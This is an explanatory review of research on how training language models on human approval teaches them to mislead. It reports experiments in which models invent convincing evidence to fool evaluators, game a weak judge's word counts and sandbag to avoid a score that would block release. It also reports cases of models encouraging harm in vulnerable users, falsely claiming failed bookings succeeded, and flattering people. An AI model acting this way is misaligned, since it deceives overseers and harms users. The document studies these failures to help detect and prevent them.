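| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance.

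The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. But the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

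They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method could almost perfectly detect bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models trained in this study.

### Was the experiment a fair test?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems found by inspecting the code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model saw so little of the passage during training that it could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of questions, and a model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In a repeat of the original training, the model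 chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and so did the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

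Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper did not mention it, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

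They did not repeat the human measurements, so their criticism does not affect the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The programming result also looks more reliable than the other two, although the training set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The rerun is some evidence for the view, because accuracy improved greatly once the reward model could see the passage. But the language model gained the same text at the same time, so the rerun does not isolate the effect of showing it to the reward model.

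The models Wen and colleagues used are a more obvious limitation in 2026. They had about seven billion parameters, and the question-answering model could read at most 4,096 tokens, so some passages were cut short, which is now easy to avoid. But newer systems do more of their work where evaluators don't see it, in web searches and long sequences of commands, and Lang and colleagues expected the share they do see to shrink.

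*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar effect in a much stronger model, GPT-5 Thinking, which was deliberately trained against a weak AI judge. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the weak judge rated its answers as more accurate, while a stronger judge rated them as less accurate. The experiment shows that a more capable model can still exploit what its evaluator can't check. It can't show how often this happens with careful human raters, because the judge was an AI chosen for its weakness.

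### Indifference to truth

A model that makes more false claims after training may have become confused, or it may have stopped reporting what it can still work out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Machine Bullshit*. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for its truth.

They used a simulated shop in which a customer sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of features, in which the researchers marked the feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. They compared the language model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the feature was absent, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8%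 to 67.9%. When it was unknown, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues put the question to it in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to the feature being present. They then compared these probabilities with what it told customers:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Someone who always claims the opposite of what they believe also scores 0, because lying consistently requires attention to the truth. After RLHF the index rose by about 0.29. The model's estimates deteriorated much less than its claims, so it seems that the model could still estimate the truth but reported it less reliably. The multiple-choice probabilities measure belief only indirectly, but they make it unlikely that the model was simply confused.

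Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also became more common and did more damage. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. A fact-checker who looks only for false sentences would miss this. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each type of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their decisions. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and a useless one scores −1. After training, paltering was the most harmful of the four types they studied, ahead of claims made without evidence.

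The shop setting made this kind of failure more likely. The customer could not check anything before giving a rating, and a language model played the customer during training. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four types of misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. The AI judge that labelled the answers agreed with the majority of human labellers in 70–90% of cases, but the humans often disagreed among themselves.

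### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who has just bought a television doesn't yet know whether the assistant misled them. In an earlier paper, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting feedback only once the customer would know. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates the consequences. The simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a choice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after the simulation shows whether the product has the required feature.

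An evaluator who rates a conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on how the assistant described it. If the simulation is sometimes wrong, the feedback will contain errors, but the assistant can't increase its reward by making the outcome sound better.

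Liang and colleagues tested the method with 200 people, who chatted with an assistant trained on either immediate or delayed feedback. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on delayed feedback |
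|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, the first assistant's customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet their initial ratings were as high as the other group's. Fitting a reward model to those initial ratings, however carefully, would not have revealed which assistant was honest.

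Even with delayed feedback, nearly a quarter of customers had regrets. Delayed feedback also works only if the simulation includes the harm and runs long enough for it to appear. A customer notices a missing feature on opening the box, but the harm from bad pension advice might take thirty years to appear, and a false claim about medieval history may never harm the reader. Liang and colleagues warn that longer causal chains will need more elaborate simulations.

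### Helping evaluators check

The simplest remedy is to show evaluators more, as the white lines did for the robot hand. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests how much this can help, but even with the full passage the model was wrong on 28% of questions. Tools help only if the evaluator knows what to check. Wen's programmers could run the code and test it however they liked, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. More time might have helped, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or compare evaluators of different ability.

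If evaluators can't be shown more, developers could still account for what they miss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had led to deceptive inflation or overjustification. They gave the learning algorithm a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three cases, though they say one of those was luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not learn from the feedback that the evaluator objected to the suppression. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

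Another approach is to have language models assist the evaluator by criticising an answer, arguing against it in a debate, writing test cases or breaking the task into smaller parts. A critic that points to line 40 of a program saves the evaluator from searching the other 200 lines. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that, with one exception, researchers had mostly not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, so it is uncertain how many would go undetected. An evaluator who can't check the answer may also be unable to check the criticism, and a critic rewarded for sounding convincing would have the same incentive as the model it criticises.

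### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

If a model can often tell that it has cut corners, a developer can try to make it report this. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn extra reward by admitting it without losing what it gained by cheating.

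Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model may earn more reward by confessing honestly even if the confession judge makes mistakes. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of faking a solution successfully, so faking earns more. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the judge half the time. An honest confession can include evidence, such as the trick that beat the tests, so the judge has to check only that one point. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more than a second deception.

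In the word-count experiment, the same weak judge scored the confessions. The model's answers became more misleading during training, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. In a wider range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That average includes cases where it had nothing to confess, so the model left more than 4.4% of its faults unreported.

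Most of the faults that confessions missed came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. A confession can't help with those errors, and an evaluator may overlook them too. Barak and colleagues also found that further training made confessions worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a score that would have stopped its release. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. They leave the misleading answer unchanged, so someone still has to read the confession and act on it.

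### Better checking and the taste for flattery

All these remedies assume that evaluators would choose the honest answer if they could recognise it. The shop experiment supports this assumption for purchases, because people lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant by more than a point once they learned the outcome. Sharma's results with crowd-workers also support it. The workers' preference for corrections weakened on harder misconceptions, and a preference for agreement alone would not obviously depend on difficulty.

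This explanation is weaker when nothing is hidden from the rater. If a user shares a mediocre poem, the rater can read every line and may still prefer the answer that calls it moving. More time and better tools would not change that choice, and a simulated future might only show the user feeling pleased. When Liang and colleagues ran their shop-trained models on a general test of trustworthiness, delayed feedback raised the average score for avoiding invented claims from the original model's 0.44 to 0.50. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. This is weak evidence that flattery has a different cause, because they had not trained the models against it.

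A developer could separate the two causes by asking raters to compare the same answers twice, first under normal conditions and then with the relevant facts already checked for them. If false but agreeable answers won less often the second time, the drop would show how much the raters' limited view had contributed. Suppose their win rate fell from 73% to 60%. In the earlier example where agreement starts at 30%, training at β = 3 would then raise it to 59% instead of 90%, so better checking would have removed about half of the increase.

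## The view that approval is the wrong target

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a friend's wedding. The chatbot replies that they had every reason to, and the user feels better and clicks thumbs-up. The rating is accurate because the user did like the answer, so more careful labelling would not change it. Fact-checking tools would not change it either, since the user already knows what happened. But if people enjoy hearing that they were right more than they benefit from it, training on such ratings will make the chatbot's advice worse.

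In both explanations so far, human judgement is a measure of quality that sometimes goes wrong. The more radical view is that approval is a poor target even when developers measure it perfectly. A company can reward its model for good ratings, for engagement (how long or how often people use the product) or for changing people's opinions. All of these depend on the person's state after reading the answer. A model can therefore get a higher reward by answering better, or by changing the person's mood, beliefs or expectations. Training will favour changing the person when that is easier.

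Under the formula for ideal RLHF training, the users who reward harmful answers are the most likely to receive them. In an invented service, 2% of users are vulnerable and score encouragement to do something harmful two points above sound advice, while everyone else scores it two points below. The starting model gives harmful encouragement 1% of the time, whoever is asking. Training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever users have revealed about themselves. At β = 3, vulnerable users get harmful encouragement 80% of the time and other users almost never do. The rate across all users is 1.6%, which an auditor could easily mistake for no change.

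The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the vulnerable group, so being rare doesn't protect its members if their messages reveal that they belong to it. Real training might still miss a group that rarely appears in the data.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. After each round, training made answers with very good ratings more likely and answers with very bad ratings less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users. The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

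| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing that the booking had worked | To claim that it had, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
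| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In these first runs, every user gave ratings that a model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Short background descriptions gave signs that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved properly with the rest. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as they distinguished these users in some other way.

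Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained this way to write out its reasoning before answering, although its training had not involved written reasoning. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. Its reasoning often included open willingness to mislead users for their supposed benefit. The researchers acknowledge that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

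Recruited raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will compare its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When a user supplies the reward, by contrast, they have already revealed a good deal about themselves during the conversation.

Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, the experiment cannot show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues call the rewards in the advice setting unrealistic. They did establish that a small exploitable group is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. The problem is not limited to one small model, since Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Training over conversations of up to ten turns, which might be expected to produce subtler manipulation, was too unstable to make the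 behaviour much worse.

### Safeguards that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep user feedback while avoiding the harm. In the first, they mixed public safety data into every round of training. Even when these data made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The models did score better on standard safety tests, so the safeguard made them look safer than they were.

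In the second, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk customers out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline cases that got through.

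Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user was exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched those of the starting model. The tests contain none of the cues the model learned to respond to, so an auditor would need prompts like those used in training, which outsiders rarely have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

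OpenAI had a related problem with real users after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the reported case of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

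OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

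Before the release, offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

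The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on all of these. The offline evaluations depended less on what users liked, but they didn't cover sycophancy in enough depth. The only remaining warning was the testers' unease, which OpenAI had no formal way to weigh against good test results.

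By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase for volunteers and announce changes more clearly. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

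The episode is the best evidence that approval ratings can cause this problem in a real product, but it does not isolate their effect. OpenAI did not report how the same update behaved without the new signal, and memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI published its explanation a week after the rollout and described it as an early assessment.

### Rewarding changed opinions

A reward for persuasion is not meant to measure quality. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied nearly 77,000 adults in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model trying to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would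 move.

In later conversations, the language model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. For two open models from Meta, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which roughly matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their 12 or 20 drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

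Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points and barely changed persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came from selecting replies for their predicted effect, not from imitating persuasive conversations.

The most persuasive models gave a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring replies to the individual added less than half a point on average. Most of this persuasion is closer to argument than to manipulation, which is evidence against the claim that exploiting people's weaknesses is generally the best way to influence them.

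The false claims may not have helped the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones did not change opinions more. In this report's terms, many of these falsehoods would count as errors that come with saying more, because the reward did not depend on their being false. They still mislead people who believe them. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22 factual claims per conversation, and almost 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16% across all conditions.

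An auditor who compared this reward model's predictions with actual changes in opinion might find nothing wrong. But the model can predict persuasion accurately and still select false answers.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Companies and campaigns also compete to persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and post about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the model then learned to produce messages like the one the majority chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout.

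The trained models won more often, and GPT-4o found more problems in their messages. For example, the baseline pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training with the audience's comments, the pitch praised its soft silicone, which was not in the product description. The figures below are for training with the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
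|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8%, 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. For Qwen, disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which they report as a 188.6% rise. Two of their three headline comparisons also mix results from different training runs. For example, they pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the gain comes from training without the audience's comments, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

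The link between winning and misleading people is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but its sales hardly improved, while Llama's posts won more followers and became more accurate. Training on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change comes from competition and how much from any further training.

The simulated customers represented real ones well. When people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, they chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

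### Why users prefer answers that mislead them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an AI adviser more when it agreed with them, at least over one conversation. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents on time.

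The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, these effects reached 62% and 28%. When participants wrote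 to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it objective or fair. Participants thought less of a reply when they learned it came from an AI system, but it influenced them no less. A warm tone did not change a reply's effect on their judgement.

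This problem is harder than the one Liang and colleagues studied, in which a misleading shop assistant's customers lowered their ratings once they knew the outcome. Someone who has become more certain they are right may never discover a mistake, and if the friendship ends, they can blame the friend. Waiting to ask for a rating would then do little good. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, particularly if the company measures satisfaction by whether users come back.

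The study compared approval with disapproval, so it does not show how either differs from a neutral answer. In the study, people often read attempts at neutrality as support. It also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, so the effect on their actual relationships is unknown.

The Reddit results suggest that the problem is more the approval of the person seeking advice than human judgement in general. People outside the conflict readily told posters that they were wrong. If a developer asked an outsider to rate the same exchange, the flattering answer might well be rated lower, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts.

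The evidence on engagement is thinner. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. Endorsement may keep people talking, or people with strong delusions may talk more and draw more endorsements. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion chatbots, treats harms inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses to test, and separates them from observed harms, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users.

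### Can other rewards keep approval in check?

User ratings also contain information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code and sees it crash has found a fault that a recruited rater with five minutes might have missed. OpenAI defended the ratings on these grounds even while explaining what had gone wrong, noting that a thumbs-down usually means there was a problem. The obvious reply to the radical view is that developers should keep the ratings and combine them with rewards for accuracy and sound advice.

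How well this works depends on the weights. Suppose that users' ratings favour flattery over frank advice by two points, and that the developer's other reward favours frank advice by one. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the advantage of flattery is

2w − (1 − w)

which is positive once w exceeds one third. For a vulnerable user whose ratings favour flattery by four points, it becomes positive at one fifth. The table shows how often the trained model would flatter each user at β = 5 if the starting model did so 20% of the time.

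| Weight on user ratings | Ordinary user | Vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 97% |

A modest change in the weights on the rewards can turn a model that flatters less than before into one that flatters more, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of several harmless-looking changes adding up. A weight chosen for the average user can also leave vulnerable users badly exposed. The calculation assumes that the other reward detects all flattery. In the booking experiment, the filter detected lies but missed subtler discouragement, so giving the filter more weight would not have stopped the discouragement.

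Later results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy substantially once they measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, reports significant progress. According to figures quoted in the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, which the company had studied before but not made part of its release process. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

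*GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that the improvement is large but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when filtering replaced lies with gentle discouragement, though OpenAI's figures show no sign that this happened with GPT-5. The OpenAI reward model that Sodhi and colleagues examined in 2026 still favoured mild sycophancy, so something else in training has to counteract that preference.

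Sycophancy remains concentrated in certain subjects. In an Anthropic study of people asking its model, Claude, for personal guidance, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The software developer Simon Willison quoted these figures in May 2026. Such subjects rarely have a fact or test result that could be used to reward honesty. Cheng's participants also preferred sycophantic answers about relationship conflicts.

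Even negative ratings can train a model to conceal errors. In the booking experiment, simulated users gave poor ratings when the model told them about an error. The error was real, but the ratings penalised the model for reporting it, and the model learned to stop doing so. A developer could instead read the conversations that users disliked and repair the faulty booking tool, without using the ratings as reward. The model would then gain nothing by concealing a failure, although users who never learned that their booking had failed would still not complain about it.

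## The view that the reward model itself can be inspected

Anyone with access to a reward model can look for a preference for flattery in its scores, so on this view it matters less whether the preference came from the raters' tastes, from what they couldn't see or from users' thumbs-up ratings. The model can score a million answers overnight and gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a rater tires after a few hundred comparisons and often can't explain them. An auditor can change a single sentence of an answer and see how much the score changes.

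Developers can also inspect the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. If they find a bad preference, they can retrain or discard the reward model before any language model learns from it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) argue in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that inexpensive audits like this should become a routine part of development. Such audits might prevent cases like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, where the company understood what its new mix of rewards favoured only after the model had reached users.

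The main practical obstacle to inspecting reward models is lack of access. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major lab had openly released a reward model. Outsiders have therefore mostly studied open models, and most of what is known about the reward models behind commercial chatbots comes from the companies themselves.

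### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. Christian and colleagues did this with one-token answers on ten open reward models, which is how they first found the split between "Love" and "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma 2 vocabulary about 256,000, including words in many languages, scraps of code and emoji. Sorting the scores ranks every token, so the auditor is certain to find the best and worst one-token answers.

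The lowest scores were more worrying than the highest. One Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while a Llama-based model from the same developer gave them mostly to fragments of code. But the Llama-based model also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear mainly in the rejected answers of safety data, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves.

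They then compared the reward models with people, using a website where more than 12,000 visitors had ranked about 7,500 things and ideas by choosing between pairs. On average, a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Some disagreement is to be expected because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not, but it is harder to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places that way.

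Scoring every possible answer is impractical much beyond one token, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers and two thousand trillion three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that starts from a meaningless string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, guided by the network's gradients. With one Gemma-based model, the search found that "LIFE." preceded by the two asterisks that begin bold text scored 9.4, whereas the best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that raters would choose the first answer 99% of the time, which is implausible for real raters.

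Such extremes matter mainly under strong optimisation pressure. If the starting model gives an answer one time in a million, and that answer scores five points more than all the others, its probability rises to only about 0.015% at β = 1 but to 77% at β = 3.

For an audit of deception, the greater limitation is that a one-word answer leaves little room to mislead. It can be false, but it can't hide a risk among other details or express unwarranted confidence. The rankings are therefore better evidence of a reward model's values than of whether it favours honest answers.

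### Turning the scores into a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to understand scores for answers of ordinary length. Their tool, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. A language model acts as a judge, reads the rubric and gives a probability that one answer is better than another. The search tries to bring that probability, q, close to the reward model's own, p. It measures the mismatch on each pair with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

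mismatch = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred and the judge also says 80%, the mismatch is zero. It is 0.09 if the judge says 60%, and 0.83 if the judge says 20%. ARGO tries to make the average over many pairs as small as possible by repeating four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
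2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models they had trained, one on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' reward model ranked relevance and concrete output highest, and valued usable lists, code or steps "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and a confident tone that confirmed what the user had hinted at. Caution or refusing to guess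 could lower an answer's score.

The experts' rubric penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. It scored a clarifying question above a guess and marked down validation that didn't suit the context. The two groups had also judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast isn't only a matter of taste. A developer who read both rubrics would still know which reward model was more likely to train a model to flatter.

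For the ordinary users, a judge using such a rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sodhi and colleagues fitted rubrics directly to the users' choices, agreement reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out inconsistent choices. Even at 76%, the judge and the reward model disagree on roughly one pair in four, and a preference that matters only in a small group of conversations, such as those with vulnerable users, could fall entirely within those pairs. ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole domain, so it can easily miss preferences that apply only in part of that domain.

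The wording of a rubric can mislead too. The ordinary users' rubric includes accuracy and sound reasoning, but a reward model that scores whatever looks accurate would produce much the same line in a rubric unless the test pairs included polished but false answers. In a second experiment, on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout but broken buttons.

Sodhi and colleagues do not know whether deleting an unwanted line from a rubric and training on what remains would reliably remove the corresponding behaviour from a language model.

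### Checking the explanations

A rubric that predicts scores may still misidentify what causes them. If confident answers also tend to be longer, a rubric item about confidence could fit the data even though the reward model responds only to length. The obvious check is to edit an answer and score it again.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into the training of a model that explains reward scores. The explainer reads two answers and names specific behaviours that might account for the gap between their scores. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. The explainer learns from which of its suggestions pass this test.

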